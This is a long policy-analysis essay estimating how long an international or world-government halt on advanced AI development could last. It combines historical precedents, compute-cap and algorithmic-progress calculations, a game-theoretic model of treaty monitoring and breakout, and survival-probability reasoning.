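4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

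This would solve the succession problem, because the ruler who mattered would never die. MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He adds that people might live indefinitely, or design their successors to share their values.

A power enforcing a halt couldn't carry out the first step, training an AGI that reliably enforces a constitution. That would require solving the alignment problem, and the halt exists because nobody has solved it. If the rulers did solve it, they could lift the halt, so how long it could last would no longer matter. If they wrongly believed they had solved it, they would be giving control of the army to a machine whose goals they didn't understand.

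How much this weakens the argument depends on the level at which the halt stops AI. MIRI's early stop would leave a world power with little more than better surveillance. The expert-level systems that Plan A allows may be enough to run a police force and watch for plots, but they are supposed to stay under guard, and a ruler who put them in charge of the guards would defeat the purpose of guarding them.

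MacAskill also argues that a government might make itself permanent in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. Suppose each stage is twice as long as the last and they have a 90% chance of surviving each one. They would then have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of completing seven stages, or 1,270 years. If their risk of losing power instead stayed at 1% a year, close to the rate in the first stage, their chance of lasting that long would be about three in a million. The difference comes entirely from the yearly risk halving at each stage, so something has to keep making the rulers safer, which in MacAskill's account is mainly the rapid progress that follows AGI.

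The same problem affects his claim that upheavals will stop once society has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. A halt would stop progress long before that point. People would know that a far more powerful technology was possible, and some would know roughly how to build it.

Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called it one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He also described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

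### Rulers who want what they have banned

A government can ban something for its subjects and keep doing it itself. The Ming emperors of China banned private overseas trade from 1371, but from 1405 the court sent large fleets as far as East Africa. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while expanding its secret programme. The rulers of a world power would control the chips, the inspectors and the scientists, so they could break their own halt more easily than anyone else could.

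The rulers of a single world power might have several reasons to end a halt. A regime facing a revolt or an epidemic might want a stronger AI to deal with it. MacAskill expects advanced AI to lead to technology that greatly extends human life, and a dying ruler who could order its development might not care much about a risk his grandfather's generation had warned about. Advisers hoping for promotion would probably tell him that they could keep the new system under control.

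Under a treaty, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would watch each other, and each side would have the means to respond to a violation. A single world power would be inspecting itself. If it secretly broke the halt, nobody outside the government could catch it, and no other state could respond. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on LessWrong, considers a related proposal to empower a global government against dangerous inventions, and concludes that it would probably increase existential risk overall.

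The main argument on the other side is that a ruler without rivals would not fear that somebody else will develop AI first, and that fear causes much of the pressure to develop it today. Such a ruler would also have more to lose than anybody else from an AI that escapes control. A cautious ruler might keep a halt for decades for purely selfish reasons, without having to persuade a parliament or a rival. This seems a strong reason to expect a secure world power to break a halt less often than a country in a race would.

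A single world power would prevent a race between rivals only while its rulers stayed united. If they split into two factions fighting over the succession, the factions would be in the same position as the US and China are now, except that they would be at war and the old regime's inspectors would have gathered the chips in a few known places. Each faction would have to worry that the other was already using its share of the chips to develop advanced AI.

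### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The closest test of this is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. For two centuries they had no serious foreign enemy and no equal at home, and they restricted a powerful technology that the country already had.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in huge numbers for civil wars. After the Tokugawa family won, it took control of the main gunsmiths and limited whom they could supply. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then abandoned firearms for the sword, partly because samurai despised a weapon that let a peasant kill a warrior from a distance. Writing during the nuclear arms race, Perrin offered Japan as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

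Historians of Japan have criticized this account. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common, especially in villages, where farmers used them against boar and deer. The lords also kept guns in their armouries. The shoguns licensed and registered firearms but never abolished them. Japanese guns changed little mainly because nobody had a war to fight after the government crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638.

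If the critics are right, Japan is poor evidence that a ban on a technology can last, but it does support part of the case for a world power. Without rivals, Japan's rulers lost interest in better weapons, and weapons stopped improving for about two hundred years with little enforcement. Interest in advanced AI probably wouldn't fade as easily because, unlike a better musket, a better AI might be useful even to someone without an enemy, by curing diseases or making its owner rich.

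The restrictions also ended in the two ways that would threaten a halt. First, the rulers relaxed them. The shoguns had long forbidden the lords to build large ships, but lifted that ban in 1853, within months of the American fleet's first visit. Second, the country split. The western domain of Chōshū bought thousands of modern rifles from foreign merchants in 1865 and defeated the shogun's armies the following year, and the regime fell soon afterwards. A world power would face no foreign fleet, so nobody can say how long the restrictions would have lasted in its position. Even if we ignore that difference, a single case that ended after about 245 years is consistent with any yearly chance of ending from 0.01% to 2.3%.

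### The rates that remain defensible

A halt under a single controlling power could fail if the power fell or split, if a new ruler dropped the halt, or if a sitting ruler broke it. The table gives a low, middle and high yearly rate for each, under the simplifying assumption that no successor regime would continue the halt.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power falls or splits | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
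| A new ruler drops the halt | 0.05% | 1% | 2% |
| A sitting ruler breaks it | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
| **Total** | **0.3%** | **2.5%** | **7%** |
| Chance of lasting 30 years | 91% | 47% | 12% |
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 74% | 8% | 0.1% |

The middle column uses the 1% left after removing foreign enemies and popular revolts, and the 1% a year for new leaders that the evidence on succession suggested. The 0.5% for a sitting ruler is a guess, and means that about one ruler in twenty would break the halt during a ten-year reign. The high column treats the world power as a new and insecure autocracy.

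The low column assumes that the rulers solve the succession problem and that the regime fails about half as often as ancient empires did. This roughly matches what believers in permanence seem to expect. Caplan's 5%, for example, combines the chance that a totalitarian world government appears with the chance that it then lasts a thousand years. If he put the chance of its appearing at 50%, the chance of its lasting that long would be 10%, which implies a yearly failure rate of 0.23%. Even at 0.3%, a halt would have only a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, so a cultural plateau would need a more stable power than the low column assumes.

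A world power enforcing a halt would have banned superintelligence, but people who expect it to keep the halt almost indefinitely usually rely on arguments about a government that has superintelligence. Without it, there is little case for an annual failure rate far below 0.3%. But history can't rule out 0.3%, or even 7%, because no state has ever governed the whole world. Every past empire had outsiders, and none had cameras that could recognise a face. Even a century of experience with one such power would not settle what the rate is, since a power with a 0.3% annual rate has a one-in-four chance of failing in that time.

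The estimate therefore uses a 2.5% chance each year that a halt under a single world power ends, with a range from 0.3% to 7%. This is lower than the 4% used for an agreement between rivals, and it raises the chance of the halt lasting thirty years from 30% to 47%. These figures apply only once such a power exists, and they leave out the risk of a war that might be needed to create it.

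## How technical progress wears a halt down

The failure rates taken from treaties, bans and regimes reflect how often people abandon a commitment. A halt on advanced AI could also fail while every government keeps its promise, because the training compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling and the number of chips that could supply it keeps growing. A group that could not build a superintelligence in the first year of a halt might manage it in the fifteenth. The yearly failure rate should therefore rise the longer a halt lasts, and rise faster if more research and chip-making continue.

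### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues propose three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time, had needed.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that already exists.
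- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the training uses only methods on an approved list.

A fourth limit, on hardware, requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so somebody with undeclared chips could easily reach the lowest limit but not the highest.

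Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous either, so they chose a low cap that leaves some room for better methods. They set a separate limit on further training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and published many of them. Governments can't take back the published models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

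The draft also restricts research into better ways to train general AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and better methods of making them. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons to do it here. First, the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. Second, progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, somebody might find a different approach to AI that needs so little compute that the cap would be useless.

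They think governments could enforce these restrictions because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Intelligence agencies could track that many people. But a different approach to AI might need only a handful of researchers and ordinary computers, which would be much harder to find.

### How fast the gap closes

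Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, 100 times the draft's cap. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a gap of size *G* closes after *t* years, where

t = ln G / ln g

At a threefold yearly gain, *t* is 4.6/1.1, or 4.2 years. After that, developers could build the dangerous system without breaking the cap. The last column shows how long the required compute would take to fall to 10²² FLOP, an amount the draft would let anyone use without telling inspectors.

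| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until the system fits under the cap | Years until it fits under the unmonitored limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 | 35 |

The last row represents a research ban that mostly works. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.3-fold yearly gain is about a quarter of a threefold one, so the ban would stop three quarters of the usual progress and make the halt last four times as long. No plausible change to the cap would extend the halt as much. Making the cap ten times stricter would add only 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

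The coalition could keep lowering the cap as methods improved. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, which either the US or China could block. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. To keep up with methods that improve threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one H100 within about two and a half years, and to roughly the power of one good gaming card in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

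### Where progress stands in December 2026

The threefold-a-year figure is an average from before 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a similar estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. But its own experiments suggest that much of the gain appears only in large training runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by today's standards, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. If that pattern holds for larger models, capping the size of training runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap.

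How much algorithmic progress would slow is disputed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of this progress: how much less compute a given capability needs, and how much more capability a given amount of compute buys. The second better fits a developer working under a cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that companies now gain tenfold a year, and guesses that they get such figures by comparing the compute used for each new model with what the previous year's methods would have needed to match it. Because the new model is also bigger, this overstates the gain at a fixed size. In an illustration with invented numbers, Davidson's correction lowers the gain only from about threefold to 2.5-fold. If the real correction were similarly small, a cap alone would still allow substantial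 progress.

Progress also seems to have sped up this year. In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models (a lower figure means better prediction), measured before any later training to make them more useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. These figures combine the effects of bigger training runs and better methods, so they don't show that efficiency is improving that much faster. However, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

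A more mundane explanation, from a LessWrong commenter, is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). If so, the recent pace is temporary, because OpenAI is catching up. The episode would still show how a halt could fail suddenly, since researchers in a halt could also accumulate ideas for years without being able to test them on a large model.

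Capability can rise without any change in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability, and it also attributes this to models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

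OpenAI has suggested capping perplexity instead of compute. Developers couldn't get around such a cap by finding methods that reach the same perplexity with less compute. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that developers would put more effort into that stage and use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call a perplexity limit worth having but easy to game, and prefer other ways to slow development.

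When AI becomes cheaper to use, a dangerous system doesn't necessarily become equally cheap to train. Developers can make AI cheaper to use by training a small model to imitate a large one, but somebody has to train the large one first. Cheaper use also matters to a halt because it lets more people use existing AI for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that existing models were too weak to help much with such research. Davidson thinks work done by AI has since made AI research roughly twice as fast (*Updates from METR report*, 2026).

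Published models are also already on private computers. If a halt began today, inspectors could limit further training of these models only by finding the chips used for it.

### How long the others have to respond

In a secret breakout, the response window matters at least as much as the size of the gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models mathematically how that window shrinks. In the model, two countries agree to a 36-month pause, loosely based on Plan A. Both stop at or just below AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research, with one country (the follower) six months behind the other (the leader). They continue safety research and keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months.

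If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning that it learns what the leader has already worked out. With the leader stopped and the follower's own research running at a constant speed *a*, the follower's total speed is

a + δG

where *G* is the remaining gap and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. The time it needs to catch up is then

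T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. A follower six months behind doesn't catch up in six months, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. With *u* at about 3.9, it takes twelve. Gan chose values that give this result, based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, and in the full model diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

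While both countries comply, the gap between their best AI systems stays the same. But the follower has more chips each month, so it could close the gap faster. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, and the catch-up time still falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. In Gan's model, each values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

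| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating. With monitoring, inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a response window of *w* months is exp(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once

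exp(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring.

The governments will accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Cooperation gives each of them a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, and monitoring lowers that payoff by 27*m*, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate inspectors would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the *critical window*, 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up faster than that, deterring it would take so much monitoring that each government would do better in a race. In Gan's model, the follower can catch up that fast from month 18.9.

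| Change to the model | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
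| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. Cheaper monitoring helps more than the table suggests, because cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, since the pause is due to end 4.2 months later, before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the first day, because the follower's initial window of 12 months is already too short.

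Deterring a government from cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping one that tries. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, but the 32% chance of failure is enough to make trying not worth it. A government that badly misjudged its chances, or cared less about catastrophe than Gan assumes, might try anyway. To cut the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either government would pay for.

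### Whether anyone would find out in time

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would watch declared data centres continuously, intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, but that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. As training methods improve, dangerous training can move to smaller sites, so it gets harder to detect while the time available to respond also gets shorter.

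The draft also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so either the US or China could veto an inspection of itself. The other side would learn something from a veto, though probably not enough to justify restarting a race.

Weapons treaties suggest that both detection and response could be much slower than Gan assumes. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for seventeen years. If secret AI programmes took that long to find on average, inspectors would have about a 6% chance of finding a given one within twelve months. In the main version of the model, the leader can also restart at once, whereas the US took five years to leave the INF Treaty after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it. Chips and power use are easier to monitor than germs, and governments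 might act faster if they thought everything was at stake. But in the model, a two-month delay is enough to end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

### How much weight the months can bear

Gan says that the calibration is illustrative and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan did not base the values for survival and control on evidence, and small changes in them affect the results. If the leader expected 60% of control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the last date would fall to month 2.9.

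Convincing governments that AI is extremely dangerous wouldn't necessarily make a halt between them more stable. The 40% risk from a race is lower than in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, where unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses that figure, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race looks so deadly that the leader would do better to stay paused even if the follower broke out, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the follower. The threat becomes believable later, once safety research has made a race survivable. If the scenario's risk is 25% instead, the governments gain too little from the pause, and the agreement lasts about three days.

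Gan also counts a country as having lost as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to reach the model's most advanced level of AI, at month 39.6, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead can do lasting harm, such as through a cyberattack or a military threat. But the US and China may be more evenly matched than the two countries in the model, and a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

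In every version where the response window starts above zero, it shrinks as compute grows, so this general result is more robust than the specific dates. But it depends on compute continuing to grow, which a halt could prevent.

### If chip production is also capped

Compute that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, the length of Plan A's full halt. Governments that jointly controlled the supply of chips would have little reason to allow that growth. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth, but doesn't require it to. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the chips and the factories. They think a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout, but they judged that the loss of existing AI would outweigh this benefit.

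Gan doesn't model a cap on production, but one of the paper's formulas makes a rough calculation possible. It applies to two equally capable countries, where a breakout becomes decisive after twelve months of full-speed progress. The last month in which cooperation is supportable is

d = (1/γ) × ln[(exp(12γ) − 1) / (exp(6.89γ) − 1)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, or half that of compute. The table treats better training methods as if they were extra chips, and keeps the starting window at twelve months throughout.

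| Chips | Training methods | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| Double every six months | Improve 3-fold a year | 8 |
| Double every six months | Don't improve | 12 |
| Capped | Improve 3-fold a year | 15 |
| Capped | Improve 1.3-fold a year | 53 |
| Capped | Don't improve | No limit |

Capping chips without restricting research adds about half a year, because efficiency still triples every year, which is nearly equivalent to doubling the number of chips every six months. Restricting research without capping chips adds even less time. Doing both extends the agreement to more than four years, which is close to the five years Plan A needs but far short of the decades MIRI envisions. Making it last longer would require cheaper monitoring or governments that value the halt more than Gan assumes.

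### A failure rate that rises

These months can't serve directly as failure rates, because governments don't leave an agreement in the month when a calculation first favors leaving, and some have kept treaties for years after losing interest in them. A more cautious approach treats the size of the gap as very uncertain. Suppose it lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, and that a good research ban holds progress to 1.3-fold a year. The gap is then equally likely to close at any time in the next 35 years. If it is still open after *t* years, the chance that it closes in the following year is about 1/(35 − t), which is 3% at the start, 4% after ten years, 7% after twenty and 20% after thirty.

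Closing the gap ends the halt only if somebody realises that a dangerous system is within reach, wants to build it, and finishes before anyone intervenes. If that happens in one case out of four, which is a guess, the yearly rates add up to 0.48 over thirty years. A rate that starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year adds up to 0.45 and is easier to combine with the other rates.

The estimate therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly failure rate for every year that a halt has lasted. This figure could be as low as zero, if chips and methods both stop improving, or as high as 0.4, if the halt fails whenever the gap closes. A halt that left chip production or research unrestricted would need a figure above that range. The same addition applies to a halt under a single world power, because it would have no rival states but would still have to find small groups with increasingly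 capable hardware. On its own, the 0.1-point addition reduces the chance that a halt lasts eleven years by 6%, and the chance that it lasts thirty years by 36%.

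## Combining the rates into one estimate

Technical progress adds to the risk that a halt already faces from governments losing interest or changing hands. To get from these separate rates to one survival probability, an analyst first chooses a scenario, since an agreement between rivals and a world empire fail for different reasons. The analyst then takes a low, middle and high rate for each cause of failure, drops any cause that another rate already includes, adds the rest, and lets the technical part rise with time:

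S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = bt + ½gt²

Here *b* is the yearly rate at which governments abandon halts of this kind, and *g* is how much technical progress adds to that rate each year. H(t) is the *accumulated hazard*, the sum of the yearly rates up to year *t*. The ½ appears because a rate that climbs steadily from zero averages half its final value.

For an agreement between the US and China, *b* is 4% and *g* is 0.1 percentage points. Over thirty years, abandonment contributes 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 and technical progress contributes ½ × 0.001 × 30² = 0.45. The total is 1.65, and exp(−1.65) is 0.19, so the halt has a 19% chance of lasting thirty years. This excludes the possibility that someone ends the halt because researchers have solved alignment.

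### Which rates to add

Adding up every available rate is an easy way to get a badly wrong answer. For example, 4% a year from arms control, 2% for the collapse of China's regime, 2.7% for new leaders in both countries and 5% from civilian bans add up to 13.7%. At that rate, a halt would have a 1.6% chance of lasting thirty years, even before accounting for technical progress, compared with 30% using the arms control rate alone.

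Most of the extra 9.7 points come from counting the same failures twice. The arms control rate already includes the three treaties that newly elected American presidents left, and it is based on treaties that were in force through the Soviet collapse. Reversals of civilian bans, such as Sweden's on nuclear power, are more evidence of how often governments tire of a burdensome restraint, which is what *b* measures. The 5% and the 4% are therefore two estimates of the same rate, and an analyst can compare or average them but shouldn't add them.

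A little double counting remains because the eight limits between rivals used to estimate the 4% include the ABM Treaty, which ended mainly due to new technology. Removing the treaty's share would lower *b* to about 3.5% and raise the thirty-year figure from 19% to 22%.

Engineers face the same problem with machines that can break in several ways. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) models each hard drive as exposed to several failure mechanisms at once and failing when the first one strikes. If the mechanisms are independent, their failure rates add. The study has to assume this independence, because its data show when a drive failed but never which mechanism was responsible. Historians know something about why a treaty ended, but the causes are clearly not independent. For example, a succession struggle in Beijing would make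 both an open exit and a secret programme more likely. If two causes tend to strike in the same year, adding their separately measured rates somewhat overstates the total, because a halt can only end once.

### An agreement between the US and China

This scenario assumes that the two countries can keep everyone else from catching up, by persuasion or pressure. The abandonment rate comes from arms control treaties. In every scenario, the technical rate comes from the estimate of how fast a compute cap loses its effect.

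| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment, per year | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Added each year by technical progress | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| **Still in place after 5 years** | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| **10 years** | 82% | 64% | 37% |
| **30 years** | 55% | 19% | 1.5% |
| **50 years** | 37% | 4% | 0.01% |
| **100 years** | 14% | 0.01% | almost nil |

The low column applies only if governments keep their commitments as faithfully as they have on the most generous reading of the arms control record, and if chips and training methods stop improving altogether.

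The technical rate came from a calculation that covers about 35 years, so extending it to a hundred is questionable. If the rate stopped rising after year thirty, the middle figure for a century would be 0.1% instead of 0.01%, which makes no practical difference.

### A near-universal treaty with its own organisation

If instead nearly every country joins, and a permanent body with inspectors and a budget runs the treaty, the abandonment rate is the 2.5% taken from international organisations and alliances, with a range from 1% to 5%.

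Two other methods give about the same estimate. The first averages the rates at which limits between rivals end (about 5% a year) and near-universal bans end (about 0.5%), which gives 2.75%. The second counts any member's exit or proven breach as the end of a ban, which gives the four weapons bans a failure rate of at least 2.4% a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment, per year | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
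| Added each year by technical progress | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| **Still in place after 5 years** | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| **10 years** | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| **30 years** | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| **50 years** | 61% | 8% | 0.06% |
| **100 years** | 37% | 0.06% | almost nil |

This scenario may not deserve a lower rate. The US and China would still be the key parties, and the 160 other signatories wouldn't hold back either of them if it decided to race. The argument for a lower rate is that so many governments would sign only if belief in the danger were very widespread, presumably including in Washington and Beijing. If the other governments signed because the US and China pressured them, the 4% is the better figure.

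### A single controlling power

The causes here are separate, so their risks can be added. In the middle case, the risks from the power falling or splitting, from new rulers, and from a sitting ruler add up to 2.5% a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment, per year | 0.3% | 2.5% | 7% |
| Added each year by technical progress | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| **Still in place after 5 years** | 99% | 87% | 67% |
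| **10 years** | 97% | 74% | 41% |
| **30 years** | 91% | 30% | 2% |
| **50 years** | 86% | 8% | 0.02% |
| **100 years** | 74% | 0.06% | almost nil |

The middle column is, by coincidence, the same as the one for a near-universal treaty. The low and high columns are much further apart than the treaty's, because nobody has ever observed a world power.

### Why the middle column is not the forecast

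When the rate itself is uncertain, the chance that a halt survives is the average of the survival probabilities at the possible rates. This can be far from the survival probability at the average rate, so using the middle column as the estimate and the other two as error bars can be misleading.

Suppose an analyst thinks that a halt's yearly failure rate is either 1% or 10%, with even odds. The halt has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years at the 1% rate and a 0.7% chance at the 10% rate, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 31%. Averaging the rates first gives 5.5% a year, which implies only a 6% chance of lasting that long.

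The 6% is wrong because it describes a halt of intermediate durability, whereas the analyst thinks the halt is either sturdy or flimsy. The flimsy halt will almost certainly have ended by year fifty, but its chance of surviving that long can't be below zero, so the average chance is at least half the sturdy halt's. The economist Martin Weitzman made the same point in 1998 about uncertain discount rates, the rates at which economists mark down future benefits.

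The averages below weight the middle column of each scenario at one half and the low and high columns at a quarter each, and these weights are a judgement.

| Scenario | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | 79% | 62% | 24% | 11% | 3% | 14 years |
| Near-universal treaty | 86% | 72% | 35% | 19% | 9% | 20 years |
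| Single controlling power | 85% | 71% | 38% | 26% | 19% | 21 years |

Averaging barely changes the figures for the first decade, but it changes the later ones a lot. The chance that a halt under a single power lasts a century rises from 0.06% in the middle column to 19%, and almost all of that 19% comes from the one-in-four chance that the low column is right.

These averages also assume that the low rates go together, so that a government faithful enough for the 2% rate also manages to freeze chips and research. This is somewhat plausible, since both take determination. But if the two vary independently, the US–China figures fall to 19% at thirty years, 6% at fifty and 1% at a hundred. The true figures are probably somewhere between these and the averages.

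### What a halt's age reveals

If nobody knows a halt's failure rate at the start, each year it survives is evidence that the rate is low. In the earlier example, rates of 1% and 10% were equally likely. A halt with the lower rate has a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years, and one with the higher rate has a 37% chance. If the halt survives those ten years, the odds become about 71 to 29 in favour of the lower rate, and the expected rate drops from 5.5% to 3.6%. After thirty years it is 1.6%. The estimate falls because the halt's survival shows that it probably had the lower rate from the start, not because the halt has become stronger.

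Pooled data can show the same pattern. In a fleet of hard drives that mixes good and bad models, the bad models fail first, so the fleet's failure rate starts high and then falls, even if no single drive gets safer with age. Fragile international organisations may also fail first.

The Lindy effect is the general tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer left. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that uncertainty about the failure rate is enough to produce it, even if things don't grow tougher with age. If the rate is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, then in the long run a thing's median remaining lifetime equals its current age. The effect can survive even if the true rate is rising, as long as it doesn't rise too fast. If the rate grows exponentially, the effect disappears, which may be why a ninety-year-old doesn't have longer left than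 a fifty-year-old.

In the US–China average, the expected failure rate of a halt on AI starts at 4.5% a year and rises to 5.0% after ten years because of technical progress. It then falls to 4.3% after thirty years and 3.2% after fifty, because a halt that has lasted that long is probably one of the sturdy ones. A halt that has lasted ten years has a 61% chance of lasting ten more, almost the same as a new one. Under a single world power, survival is stronger evidence that a halt is sturdy, because the range of possible failure rates is so wide. Such a halt starts with a 26% chance of lasting fifty years, but if it lasts that long, it has a 72% chance of lasting another fifty.

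This reasoning depends on knowing that the halt has survived. An analyst in 1985 would have counted ten years of success for the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The same mistake with AI would make people more confident in a halt that had already failed.

### Forecasting from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he reasoned that his visit probably came at no special moment, so he was equally likely to be seeing the wall at any point in its life. He predicted that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell twenty years later. Under the rule, the chance that something will last at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). A ten-year-old halt would have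 a one-in-two chance of lasting at least another ten years and a one-in-four chance of lasting at least another thirty.

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the reasoning behind the rule doesn't support forecasts like these. Someone who comes across a thing at a random moment, without knowing its age, has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. But once that person learns its age, the forecast should depend only on how long such things usually last, excluding lifetimes shorter than its current age. Caves would use the rule only for something with no identifiable time scale. In an earlier paper with the same title, Caves points out that the rule gave Gott, at 46, a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

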